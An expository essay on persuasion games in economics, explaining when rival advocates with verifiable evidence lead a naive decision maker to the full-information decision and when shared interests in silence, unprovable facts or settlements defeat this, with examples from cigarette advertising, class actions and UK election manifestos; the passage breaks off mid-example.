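# When competing advocates fail to inform a naive decision maker

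## Why rival advocates can inform someone who takes evidence at face value

Many decisions depend on information from people with a stake in the result. A judge hears two litigants, a drug regulator reads the manufacturer's data, a buyer listens to salesmen, and a voter listens to candidates. Economists study such situations as persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes these as games where sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. The same models apply to courts and elections. Economists mainly ask how much of the truth reaches the decision maker when everyone who knows it would like to leave part of it out.

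The traditional view is that competition between advocates informs the decision maker. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011) traces this belief to Milton and Mill, and counts free speech, rules on media ownership and the adversarial trial among the policies it has motivated. Economists have since made the belief precise. The best-known version, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows that under the right conditions rivals can lead even a person who never asks what they left out to the decision she would make with all the facts. These conditions are demanding, and a contest that looks adversarial can still fail to meet one of them.

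In these models, one or more advocates know the state of the world, meaning the facts that matter to the decision, such as the size of a loss or the quality of a machine. Each advocate wants to move the decision in one direction and chooses what to reveal. The decision maker does not know the state and decides after seeing what the advocates show her. The benchmark for her choice is the full-information decision, the one she would make if she knew the state.

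The advocates' evidence is verifiable, so they can withhold it but cannot fake it. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, use a formulation from Milgrom and Roberts in which a message is a set of possible states that must include the true one. If a machine has quality 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the seller may announce "3", "at least 2", or "somewhere from 1 to 5", which amounts to silence. He may not announce "4 or 5", because that excludes the true quality. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that his product meets a certain standard but doesn't mention a stricter one that it fails. Cheap talk, by contrast, is a claim that the speaker can make freely and nobody can check.

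How much the decision maker learns depends heavily on how she interprets what the advocates tell her. A sophisticated decision maker allows for their motives and treats silence as a sign of bad news. A naive one takes what she sees at face value. She understands a proof when she sees one, but she infers nothing from silence or from how an advocate selected the evidence. If nobody tells her anything, her beliefs don't change.

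### One seller, two kinds of buyer

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that a sceptical audience can force a single informed party to reveal everything, a process called unravelling. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, used a laboratory game with a quality scale from 1 to 5, which is enough to show how unravelling works. Each quality is equally likely, and the seller knows which one he has and can show it or say nothing. He wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and she wants it to be right.

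Suppose the buyer at first learns nothing from silence and estimates a silent seller's quality at the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 then do better by showing it. A sophisticated buyer works this out and concludes that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. The seller with quality 3 then does better by showing it too. That leaves only sellers with quality 1 or 2 silent, for an average of 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 also shows it. Only the seller with quality 1 has no reason to, so a buyer who is shown nothing correctly estimates 1. She learns the quality in every case, even though the seller never wished to inform her.

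A fact finder can announce a rule in advance instead of working through the chain of reasoning. In an example from Sanchirico (2001), *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, a party knows that a number from one to ten is three and wants the fact finder to overestimate it. The party may report any range that contains three, and the fact finder announces beforehand that she will act on the lowest number in the range. The party's best response is to report a range that starts at three, so the fact finder learns the number.

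However, to use this rule, the fact finder has to know which way the party leans and what he could have told her. If he secretly wanted a *low* number, he would report "between one and ten", and she would act on one. Botelho's buyer cannot hold the missing standard against the seller if she has never heard of it.

Even a sophisticated buyer may learn little when she has few options. Titova and Zhang point out that the unravelling argument relies on a finely graded response, such as how much to buy, because a slightly better seller must gain something from proving that he is slightly better. If the buyer instead faces a fixed price of 2.5 and chooses only whether to buy, she buys when she hears nothing, because the average quality of 3 exceeds the price. A seller with quality 5 then gains nothing from proving it, so she cannot tell his silence from that of a seller with quality 1. In two cases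 out of five she pays more than the machine is worth. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, shows that such a game has another equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone) in which the buyer refuses whatever the seller has not proved good enough, but nothing in the game guarantees that the parties will settle on it.

Unravelling does not begin with a naive buyer. She always estimates quality at 3 when the seller is silent, so sellers with quality 1 and 2 benefit from staying silent, and the seller with quality 3 gains nothing by speaking. If the seller can also make statements such as "at least 2", the buyer does even worse, because she takes that statement to mean that 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. The table shows her estimate when each seller picks the message that is best for him.

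| True quality | Sophisticated buyer | Naive buyer, seller shows all or nothing | Naive buyer, seller may say "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |

All the naive buyer's errors favour the seller, and they grow when the seller has more ways to tell part of the truth. Real people fall between the two types. Sheth reports that buyers in earlier experiments were too optimistic about what sellers had not disclosed.

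### What Milgrom and Roberts found

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985 discussion paper; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It considered cases with one party and with several, and decision makers who take evidence at face value as well as those who do not.

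They found that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated decision maker who also knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, because unravelling can make one party enough. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where lying is possible but lowers the liar's payoff. In that model, a sufficiently sceptical audience gets almost full information from a single biased source.

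They find that competition is generally not enough to inform an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker. It can fail, for example, when both competitors want the same thing. Two manufacturers whose machines share a defect may compete fiercely for customers, but neither will tell a naive customer about the defect.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition relieves the decision maker of the need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Otherwise, they conclude, she needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

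Later writers have tended to repeat the paper's favourable findings. Botelho, who writes about trials, summarises it by its result that adversaries with sufficiently opposed interests allow even an unsophisticated decision maker to reach the full-information decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica are more guarded, referring to "restrictive preference conditions". Anyone who cites the paper to defend a particular contest therefore has to show that the contest falls under one of the two exceptions.

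### Why a wrong decision cannot last

The case of opposed interests has a short proof. Write θ for the state of the world and D(θ) for the full-information decision in that state. Write uᵢ(d, θ) for what advocate i gets when the decision is d and the state is θ. Interests are opposed if, for every state θ and every wrong decision d, at least one advocate prefers the full-information decision:

uᵢ(D(θ), θ) > uᵢ(d, θ) for some i.

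Different advocates can satisfy this inequality for different errors. No advocate has to care about the truth itself, as long as each possible mistake hurts at least one of them.

1. Suppose that the state is θ, the advocates have shown what they intend to show, and the decision maker is about to take some wrong decision d.
2. Because interests are opposed, at least one advocate would be better off under D(θ) than under d.
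3. That advocate knows θ and can prove it. Everything the others have shown is true as well, since nobody can fake evidence, so no statement on the table contradicts the proof. Once the advocate has spoken, θ is the only state consistent with all the statements.
4. The naive decision maker believes the proof and takes D(θ).
5. The advocate gains by this, and so will not leave matters at d. The same holds for every wrong decision, which means that the contest can come to rest only at D(θ).

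Such a resting point exists. If two advocates have each proved θ, neither can change anything by withdrawing their own proof, because the other's remains.

The decision maker does not need to know what the advocates want, how likely the various states are, or even which states are possible. She only has to understand a proof when she sees one and decide sensibly once she has the facts. The advocates do the strategic thinking, but an advocate only has to notice that the decision is going the wrong way and that he holds a document that would change it. This works best when advocates can answer one another until nobody has anything to add. If they must all file at once, each has to predict what the others will file, and one who predicts badly may withhold a proof that would have helped him.

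When the seller is the only one who knows the machine's quality, a seller with quality 1 benefits from the naive buyer's estimate of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, and no one can correct it. A competitor who wants the estimate to be low and can prove the quality will speak when it is 1 or 2. The seller will speak when it is 4 or 5, and at 3 the buyer's guess is already right. Statements like "at least 2" also stop working, because they inflate the buyer's estimate and so give the competitor a reason to reveal the exact figure. The competitor would also help the sophisticated buyer with the fixed price of 2.5, who could not tell a good silent seller from a bad one.

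Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition more briefly as "in each state there is a sender who wishes that state to be known". Sanesi and Vaccari also find that when two senders have opposite biases and disclosure is free and verifiable, every equilibrium under competition gives the full-information decision. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reach the same outcome for a jury that treats selected evidence as a random sample. Their result depends on opposite selections cancelling out, which is a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

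### A decision maker who serves the parties

The same proof covers the other favourable case, in which the decision maker wants what is best for the advocates themselves, although this case seems to have little to do with conflict. An arbitrator between business partners or a manager choosing a tool for two departments to share might be in this position.

Suppose D(θ) is the decision with the largest total payoff to the advocates. For any decision d with a smaller total, Σᵢ uᵢ(D(θ), θ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(d, θ), so uᵢ(D(θ), θ) > uᵢ(d, θ) for at least one advocate i. That advocate prefers D(θ) to d, as step 2 requires. The same argument works for a weighted total if no weight is negative.

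In the example of the manager choosing a shared tool, suppose tool A would be worth 10 to the first department and 4 to the second, or 14 in total. Tool B would be worth 7 and 6, or 13 in total. The manager does not know these figures and is leaning towards B, which suits the second department. The first department would gain 3 from a switch to A, so it proves the figures, and the manager switches. Switching raises the total by only 1, but the first department's own incentive is three times as large, and the second department cannot suppress the proof.

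The argument fails when the manager also cares about people other than the two departments. Suppose tool A saves the firm's customers a great deal of trouble but makes a little extra work for both departments. A manager who cared about the customers would choose A if she knew this, but both departments prefer B, so neither will mention it. "The parties' own welfare" therefore has to mean the welfare of the parties who hold the evidence, and they are seldom the only people affected by a decision in a courtroom or a legislature.

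A guarantee that rivals will lead the decision maker to her full-information decision concerns only what is best for her. Sanesi and Vaccari stress that the receiver's best choice for herself need not maximize total welfare, so better information can lower it.

### A court that expects a loss of 40

In one example, a plaintiff sues for damages, and both sides know the size of the loss but the court does not. The court expects a loss of 40, awards that sum if it hears nothing, and otherwise awards whatever loss the evidence establishes. It infers nothing from a party's silence. The plaintiff wants a high award and the defendant a low one.

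If neither side presents evidence, the court awards 40. When the true loss is 60, the defendant is content with 40 and says nothing, but the plaintiff would lose 20, so she proves the loss and the court awards 60. When the true loss is 20, the plaintiff keeps quiet in the hope of collecting 40, and the defendant proves the true figure to save himself 20. When the loss is exactly 40, neither has a reason to speak, and the award is correct anyway.

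The plaintiff might try to win more than her true loss. Suppose the loss of 60 consists of repair bills for 90 less a refund of 30 from the repairer. She shows the court the bills, all of them authentic, and leaves out the refund. Taking the bills at face value, the court would award 90. That would cost the defendant 30 more than the truth, so he produces the record of the refund, and the award falls to 60 and stays there. The plaintiff corrected an award that was too low and the defendant one that was too high, both purely for money.

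Without the defendant, the court errs in the plaintiff's favor. When the true loss is 20, she stays silent and collects 40. When it is 60, she shows the bills but not the refund and collects 90.

As long as both sides take part, the court's starting guess has little effect on the award. If the court had expected a loss of 100, the defendant would have presented evidence in both cases, and the awards would still have been 60 and 20. Legal systems usually set the starting point through a burden of proof, a rule that determines which side loses when nothing is proved. A court that awards zero unless the plaintiff proves a loss has put the burden on her. Under the conditions of this example, moving the burden to the defendant would change who has to present evidence but leave every award the same. The burden affects awards when the facts favor one side but that side cannot prove them.

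### What the proof takes for granted

Five assumptions carry the argument, and the sections that follow test them in turn. The damages case shows where each comes in.

1. For each fact that would correct a wrong decision, somebody present gains from revealing it. The refund comes to light because the defendant pays the award. If he were insured and indifferent to the amount, it would stay hidden. The worst case is a shared interest in silence, in which every advocate prefers the decision taken in ignorance to the full-information decision.

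2. The party who gains also knows the fact. A defendant who has never heard of the refund cannot raise it. Economists have often assumed this difficulty away: *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) lists Milgrom and Roberts among the many works on several senders in which all informed senders have identical information.

3. That party can prove the fact at a price worth paying, including when the fact concerns a rival. The record of the refund may sit in the plaintiff's own files. Some facts are also lopsided by nature. Lipman's illustration is a person who claims to play the piano: one who can play proves it by playing, while one who cannot has no way to prove that. A rival who wanted to expose the lack of skill would face the same obstacle.

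4. Nobody can fake a claim. Step 3 of the proof needs every statement on the table to be true, so that a proof of the real state meets no contradiction. If the plaintiff can forge a bill, the court may have two incompatible "proofs" in front of it and no basis for choosing. Sanchirico makes the point with his number from one to ten: a party who could lie would answer the fact finder's cautious rule by reporting that the number is exactly ten.

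5. There is room to present everything that matters. The defendant needs time for the refund after the plaintiff has taken hers for the bills, and the court has to take in both. Theorists call the corresponding property of evidence normality, which Lipman explains informally as the absence of costs and time limits on presenting it. A pianist who plays both classical music and blues, but has time for only one piece, cannot prove that she plays both.

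## Does any advocate gain from revealing the fact?

The defendant in the damages case disclosed the refund because hiding it would have cost him 30. For some facts, no advocate gains from disclosure. Rivals usually compete for shares of something, such as customers, money or votes, and a fact may shrink the total. Each rival can then lose if the fact comes out, so they may compete hard on everything else and never mention it.

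### When every advocate prefers ignorance

Write d₀ for the decision that a naive decision maker takes when nobody has shown her anything. In symbols, a shared interest in silence in state θ means that

uᵢ(d₀, θ) > uᵢ(D(θ), θ) for every advocate i.

The proof that a wrong decision cannot last requires this inequality to be reversed for at least one advocate. Otherwise, no advocate gains by proving θ, and the guarantee fails in that state, though it may still hold in every other state. A record of rivals correcting each other is therefore weak evidence that they will reveal θ, since they may have corrected each other only when their interests conflicted.

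Suppose two sellers each sell 50 units of the same product. Both know it is harmful, and either could prove it. If one does, only 10 of the 100 buyers will still want it, leaving each seller with 5 sales. Neither will give up 45 sales, so both stay silent, and 90 people buy something they would have refused. A sophisticated buyer might infer the harm from their silence, but a naive one learns no more from two sellers than from one.

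It is stable for both sellers to stay silent, and also for both to disclose. But both are better off silent, and a seller who expects his rival to stay silent has no reason to disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version for senders who choose how much evidence to make public. If all the senders can produce the same evidence, and any of them can add to what is already public, an amount of disclosure is stable exactly when no sender would gain from disclosing more.

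Rivals can share an interest in staying silent about a fact only if revealing it would leave them worse off as a group. Two litigants who dispute one sum of money and care about nothing else cannot both lose from disclosure, because one's loss is the other's gain. The two sellers can both lose, because disclosure cuts their combined sales from 100 to 10. Anyone judging a contest can therefore ask what the advocates would lose in total if a given fact came out.

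### When a seller breaks ranks

A fact that shrinks the market may still help one seller if it hurts the others more. Suppose he has a share s of a market of size M, and after the disclosure he would have a share s′ of a smaller market M′. If his profit on each unit stays the same, he gains by speaking when

s′M′ > sM.

The table applies this to a market that starts with 100 buyers.

| His sales before | Buyers left afterwards | His share of them | His sales after | Does he speak? |
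|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50% | 5 | No |
| 50 | 70 | 70% | 49 | No |
| 50 | 70 | 90% | 63 | Yes |
| 6 | 70 | 10% | 7 | Yes |

If the fact hurts all sellers in proportion, their market shares do not change and nobody reveals it. A seller with half the market can never gain from a fact that drives away more than half the buyers, because he would have fewer buyers than before even if he won all those who remained. A seller with 6 per cent of the market can gain even when 90 per cent of buyers leave, provided he wins more than 60 per cent of the rest. Small sellers are therefore the most likely to reveal such a fact.

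Similar reasoning applies to hidden charges. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that firms may prefer to leave add-on prices hidden, and Dahremöller (2013) contrasts their result with the classical view that firms have an incentive to reveal them. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) builds on Gabaix and Laibson's model. Suppose a service costs 50 to supply and an informed buyer would pay at most 60. Firms charge a visible price of 45, which they cannot lower, plus 35 that naive buyers overlook, and so earn 30 a sale. A firm that exposed the charges could win the whole market, but would earn at most 10 a sale. With two equal firms, each earns 15 per buyer in the market by keeping quiet, so neither exposes the charges. With four, each earns only 7.5 by keeping quiet, so one of them does. If the service costs 65 to supply, however, no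 informed buyer would pay enough to cover the cost. A firm that exposed the charges would then lose its business, so none does, however many firms compete.

### The cigarette makers

Cigarette makers had a common interest in keeping health out of their advertising. Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, nevertheless argued that their silence was unstable in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (1985). He reasoned that a firm that frightened smokers bore only part of the lost sales and could gain more than that by presenting its own brand as less dangerous.

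In the early 1950s, medical studies found that lung cancer patients were disproportionately smokers. Six firms sold nearly all American cigarettes. Lorillard, with 6 per cent of the market, introduced the filtered Kent in 1952, promised "real health protection", and showed television viewers the dark residue that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris advertised that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". According to Calfee's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), all four smaller firms used such "fear advertising", while the two largest, which together had 59 per cent of sales, never did.

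Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 per cent in 1953 and 6.1 per cent in 1954, after two decades of almost unbroken growth. To make up for that loss, a firm with 6 per cent of the market had to raise its share to about 6.6 per cent, and a firm with 30 per cent had to raise its share to about 33 per cent. The pattern of which firms spoke fits the sales condition well. The size of the fall is weaker evidence of the advertising's effect, because newspapers and magazines were reporting the cancer studies at the same time.

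The advertisers also told smokers only the part of the truth that suited them, that other brands were dangerous. Smokers learned that cigarettes were dangerous but were misled about filters. Kent yielded six times as much tar in a 1955 test as in 1952, and by 1957 several investigations had found that filter cigarettes were generally no better than unfiltered ones.

Writers disagree about why the episode ended. Calfee credits the FTC, which in the autumn of 1954 circulated draft rules against any mention of throats, lungs or doctors. The advertisements changed within months, and sales recovered in 1955. *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (Solow 2001) concludes from documents and the content of the advertisements that the industry's own collusion stopped them. The companies had certainly begun to coordinate by then. On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major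 companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and set up a committee to insist that nobody had proved that smoking causes disease (PBS, *A Council of War*). Both explanations may be partly right, since a rule that binds every firm saves a cartel from having to enforce its own agreement. On either account, the smaller firms stopped because of regulation or collusion rather than their own sales figures.

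The industry later did more than stay silent. In 2006 a US district court found that the manufacturers had conspired for decades to deny the health effects of smoking, as Judge Sentelle noted in a 2017 appeal ruling.

### Fear of an answer

Rivals may also keep quiet about facts that each would like to reveal. Suppose two sellers' machines have different faults, and each seller can prove the other's. If neither speaks, each sells 50. If only one speaks, 80 buyers remain, and 60 buy from him and 20 from the seller he exposed. If both speak, 60 buyers remain and each seller gets 30.

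If the sellers must publish at the same moment, with no chance to reply, each does better by exposing the other's fault whatever the other does, since 60 is more than 50 and 30 is more than 20, so both faults come out. If they can reply, an exposed seller will answer, because 30 is more than 20. Each seller foresees that speaking first would leave him with 30 instead of 60, so he stays silent and keeps the 50 he already has. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe equilibria of this kind, in which each sender withholds information he would like known because revealing it would provoke others to reveal more.

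A right of reply can do harm as well as good. It helps when an advocate wants the whole truth known, since he can prove everything at once and leave his rival nothing to add. It keeps advocates silent when each wants only part of the truth revealed. In a single contest, fear of a reply cannot silence an advocate who prefers the decision made with full information to the one made in ignorance. Rivals who meet repeatedly can threaten each other with more, because the reply may come in a later contest about something else.

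American cigarette and candy makers attacked each other's products in the 1920s. The American Tobacco Company told the public to "reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet". Candy sellers replied with anti-smoking brochures and warned that cigarettes would poison every organ with nicotine, and the cigarette company answered with warnings about fattening sweets. The public was getting exaggerated but useful information from both sides. According to Calfee, the two sides eventually reached a truce, reportedly with the FTC's help.

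Rivals can also pay each other to stay silent. The seller in the table who would go from 50 to 63 by revealing the fact would push his competitor down from 50 to 7. The competitor would pay up to 43 to prevent that, and the first seller would accept anything above 13. If advocates can enforce such deals, one advocate's gain from speaking no longer protects the decision maker, because the fact stays hidden whenever that leaves the advocates better off in total. Competition law generally forbids such payments between sellers, but litigants make them openly when they settle a case.

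### Opponents who settle

Suppose that a machine injures a worker, who sues the manufacturer and obtains documents showing that the safety guard fails on every machine of that model. At trial he would win 100, and publicity would expose the manufacturer to further claims worth 400. Any settlement between 100 and 500 that keeps the documents secret leaves both better off than a public trial, and they might agree on 250. If a judge has to approve the secrecy, both sides ask her for the same order, and neither will dwell on the danger to others. The worker may be fully compensated, but the machine's other owners suffer because they would stop using it if they saw the documents, and no one represents them before the judge.

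Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many and their lawyers negotiate, produce the same alignment. If a claim for $100 million has an even chance of success at trial, and the lawyers would take a quarter of any award and spend $5 million on the trial, then going to trial is worth $7.5 million to the lawyers and $37.5 million to the class, and the defendant expects to pay $50 million. Suppose the two sides propose a settlement that pays the class $20 million and the lawyers $10 million. The lawyers gain $2.5 million, the defendant saves $20 million and the class loses $17.5 million. The judge must decide whether to approve the deal, and the two parties who know how strong the claim is, the lawyers and the defendant, both want her to approve it. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who had reason to stress the claim's strength until they reached terms, have reason to stress its risks at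 the approval hearing.

The biggest cigarette companies, most US state attorneys general and the trial lawyers reached a much larger bargain on 20 June 1997, when they agreed to settle their litigation over tobacco. Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Tobacco Deal*, call it "a superb example of a win-win deal". The companies would settle largely by accepting higher cigarette taxes, which would cost them about $1 billion a year. The lawyers stood to receive around $15 billion, and Liggett, a manufacturer previously valued by the market at about $100 million, perhaps $400 million a year. Smokers, who would pay much of the tax, did not negotiate the deal. Bulow and Klemperer, who published this analysis, were academic economists with no part in the settlement. They also warned that the separate settlements with individual states would create new opportunities for collusion throughout the economy.

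### Parties that avoid the same subject

The main parties in an election sometimes leave out the same facts. This seems surprising, because a vote that one party loses usually goes to another. If only two parties competed and each cared only about winning, revealing a damaging fact would either help one of them or leave the result unchanged.

During the 2024 British general election, the director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body that analyses tax and public spending, accused Labour and the Conservatives of a "conspiracy of silence". *General election 2024 manifesto analysis* (Johnson, 2024) reports that both parties were committed to freezing tax thresholds for three more years, a tax rise of £10 billion a year that neither mentioned. Existing plans implied cuts of £18 billion a year to public investment by 2030, and likely cuts of £10–20 billion a year to services outside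 health, childcare and defence. Unless it was lucky, the winner would have to raise taxes further than it had said in its manifesto, cut some services or let debt rise for longer. *Labour and the Conservatives might regret ducking the most difficult choices* (White, 2024) found a similar credibility gap in both manifestos.

It seems neither party would have gained by bringing up the figures. Both had promised to get debt falling within five years and had ruled out increases in the main taxes, so the figures counted against both. A party that brought them up would have had to say which tax it would increase or which service it would cut, while its rival could go on promising to avoid both. The party that spoke up would also have risked losing votes to smaller parties with more generous offers.

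Those smaller parties had every reason to attack the two large ones, but that did not give them a reason to reveal the fiscal facts. Reform UK proposed £90 billion of tax cuts and £50 billion of extra spending, and said that a £150 billion package, including unspecified cuts to welfare and waste, would pay for them. The Greens wanted £80 billion a year of additional borrowing and a £90 billion carbon tax. Johnson judged both parties' proposals wholly unattainable. The Liberal Democrats were more candid, openly announcing £27 billion of tax rises, though he doubted that the measures would raise that much. Adding advocates does little to inform the decision maker if the new ones would also lose by revealing the truth.

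An outsider did reveal the facts. On 4 June the moderator of a televised debate put the accusation of a conspiracy of silence to the party leaders, but later that month Johnson reported that the parties had kept up the silence. Voters could learn the facts from the institute's work, but not from the main parties.

The same thing has happened in other British elections. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found a "disconnect from the fiscal reality" in all three main manifestos for the 2021 Scottish election. In April 2026 it concluded that none of Scotland's parties had fully faced up to the finances and that the main Welsh parties needed to be more upfront. Its analysts thought the Scottish Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos would add the least pressure to the budget, though, according to STV News' *Scotland’s political parties accused of ‘lack of realism’ over manifesto plans*. Except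 for White's, these verdicts all come from one institute, which assesses manifestos from a public finance perspective.

### Supplying the missing interest

The most direct remedy is to bring in an advocate who gains from revealing the fact. In the example of the two sellers, a health body that wants to prevent harm prefers 10 buyers to 100, so it proves the danger. It does not have to be impartial. If it presented only the most alarming studies and cut the number of buyers to 2, each seller would make only 1 sale and would gain by showing the rest of the evidence, which would bring the number back to 10. The advocates' interests are opposed again, because the health body corrects errors that leave too many buyers and the sellers correct errors that leave too few.

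Outsiders have had some effect on smoking. During the anti-smoking campaigns on American television in 1968 and 1969, cigarette sales per person fell by 6.8 per cent over two years, although Calfee notes that cigarette taxes and prices were also rising in the late 1960s. An outsider can also change what insiders gain by revealing a fact. In 1957 *Reader's Digest* and *Consumer Reports* published new tar measurements, and the smaller cigarette makers began to quote such figures against their competitors. Average tar and nicotine levels, weighted by sales, fell by nearly 40 per cent between mid-1957 and the end of 1959.

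In settlements, the people with an interest in revealing the fact are those the deal would bind or endanger. US federal rules let class members object to a proposed settlement, and a successful objector can supply what both sides left out. But in the class action above, a million claimants would lose only $17.50 each, too little for any of them to hire a lawyer. An objector can also accept money to keep quiet, as the competing seller could. Since 2018 the federal rules have required court approval for payments to objectors who withdraw. Before sealing anything under a secrecy agreement, a judge could ask who else uses the product and hear from a safety regulator.

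Where nobody suitable is available to reveal the fact, the law can order disclosure. This is the main hope for products like the service that costs more to supply than informed buyers would pay, since no seller will ever expose one. In 2006, a US court went further than a warning label and ordered tobacco companies to keep their internal litigation documents public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). The court also disbanded several industry associations, which removed a place where the companies could coordinate.

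Mandates work only if officials know what to ask for, and they can get it wrong. The FTC treated the tar figures of the late 1950s as unproven health claims, and in 1960 it negotiated an industry-wide agreement to stop advertising them. According to Calfee, the decline in tar then almost stopped. When the commission reversed its policy in 1966, the industry's advertising body objected, and figures reappeared only after two of the smaller firms left that body.

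## Can advocates prove facts about each other?

An advocate may have much to gain from exposing a fact but be unable to prove it because his rival holds the evidence. The proof that a wrong decision cannot last assumes that whoever wants the truth known can prove all of it. This is reasonable when a food company can buy a rival's salad dressing and measure the fat, but not when a film studio would need to show critics another studio's unreleased film.

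### Two drugs that nobody tests

Gentzkow and Kamenica open their paper with a case in which rivalry keeps consumers ignorant. Two companies each sell a drug. Each drug works for a given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks more likely to work. The other half buy that drug only if they think it more likely than not to work. Each company chooses, at the same time as the other, whether to run a test that shows every consumer whether its own drug works for him. The table shows the share of all consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

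| | Company 2 runs no test | Company 2 tests its own drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 runs no test** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Company 1 tests its own drug** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If neither company tests, the demanding consumers buy nothing and the undemanding ones split evenly between the two drugs. If only company 1 tests, it sells to the 20 per cent of consumers for whom its drug works. The other 80 per cent know that drug 1 is useless to them, so the undemanding half of them, 40 per cent of all consumers, buy drug 2. If both companies test, the undemanding consumers again split evenly. Each company also gains 9 per cent of the market from the demanding consumers, who buy whenever at least one drug works for them.

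Each company does better without a test, getting 0.25 instead of 0.20 if the other doesn't test and 0.40 instead of 0.34 if the other does. So neither tests, although both would sell more if both did. A merged company would test both drugs. In this market, a competition authority that blocked the merger would leave consumers less informed.

The result does not depend on the companies' common interest in winning over the demanding consumers. Suppose there are no such consumers, so that total sales are fixed and one company's gain is exactly the other's loss. With no tests, each company sells to half the market. A company that tests alone sells to 20 per cent and leaves 80 per cent to its rival, and if both test, each sells to half again. So neither company tests, even though their interests are directly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) covers contests that are also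 zero-sum but in which every sender can reveal the whole state. Full revelation is always an equilibrium in those contests.

The consumers in this example are sophisticated and calculate every probability correctly, so naivety does not cause the failure. They cannot read silence as bad news, because the companies don't know the results when they decide whether to test, so 0.2 is the correct probability that an untested drug works.

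### When each company can test the other's drug

Now suppose each company can test either drug. If nobody has tested anything, company 1 gains by testing company 2's drug, because its sales rise from 0.25 to 0.40. That leaves company 2 with 0.20, so it tests company 1's drug and raises its sales to 0.34. Neither company then gains by dropping its test, because its sales would fall to 0.20. Consumers learn everything, though each company ran its test only to take customers from the other.

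Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a condition on the evidence available to the senders. They call the evidence "Blackwell-connected" if each sender, whatever the others have revealed, can alone raise the public's information to any higher level that all of them could reach together. When this condition holds, colluding senders never reveal more than competing ones, whatever their preferences; otherwise, there are some preferences for which competing senders reveal less.

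The argument resembles the earlier proof about wrong decisions. Suppose that the senders would reveal more if they colluded than they do as competitors. Collusion gives them a larger total payoff, so at least one of them must prefer its outcome. He can produce that outcome by himself, so the competitive outcome was not an equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than the one Milgrom and Roberts give for opposed interests, because it compares competition with collusion. Colluding senders may want to hide everything, as they do when silence benefits them all.

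The condition can also fail even when every sender has something useful to reveal. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, one food company uses genetically modified ingredients and its competitor does not. Evidence about the ingredients' safety would help the first company more than it would hurt the competitor. If the first company can settle the question alone, it does. If each company can do only a limited amount of research, the first does all it can and the competitor does none, although the two would earn more in total if the competitor did research too.

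Two advocates may even fail to reveal facts that both want the public to know. Suppose each holds one of two facts, and both want the public to know both facts but would rather it knew neither than only one. Each then has reason to stay silent as long as the other does. A single advocate who held both facts would publish them together.

### A worthless product and a naive minority

Prices complicate matters further when some consumers are naive. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, study two firms that can each prove their own quality but not their rival's. The abstract of the 2023 version in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* gives the same conclusions, but the model described below is from the 2021 paper.

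1. Each firm's product is good, and worth 1 to any consumer, with probability θ. Otherwise it is worthless. Production costs nothing. Both firms know both qualities, and consumers know neither.
2. Each firm sets a price and, at the same time, either proves its own quality or stays silent.
3. A share χ of consumers are naive (the authors call them "cursed"). They value a silent firm's product at the average, θ. The rest are sophisticated and conclude that a silent firm's product is worthless.
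4. Each consumer buys the product that seems to offer the most value above its price, or buys nothing.

A firm with a good product always proves it, and a firm with a worthless one stays silent. If the two products have the same quality, competition drives both prices to zero. When both are worthless, naive consumers therefore choose badly but lose no money. Problems arise when one product is good and the other is worthless, which happens 42 per cent of the time if θ is 0.7.

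When θ is 0.7, the good firm has proved that its product is worth 1, but it cannot prove that its rival's product is worth nothing. Naive consumers therefore value the rival's product at 0.7. If that product were free, the good firm could win naive consumers only by charging 0.3 or less. It can charge 0.3 and sell to everyone, for revenue of 0.3, or charge 1 and sell only to sophisticated consumers, for revenue of 1 − χ.

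When 80 per cent of consumers are naive, the good firm would earn only 0.2 by charging 1, so it charges 0.3. Everyone buys the good product, and nobody is exploited. The same happens whenever χ is at least as large as θ.

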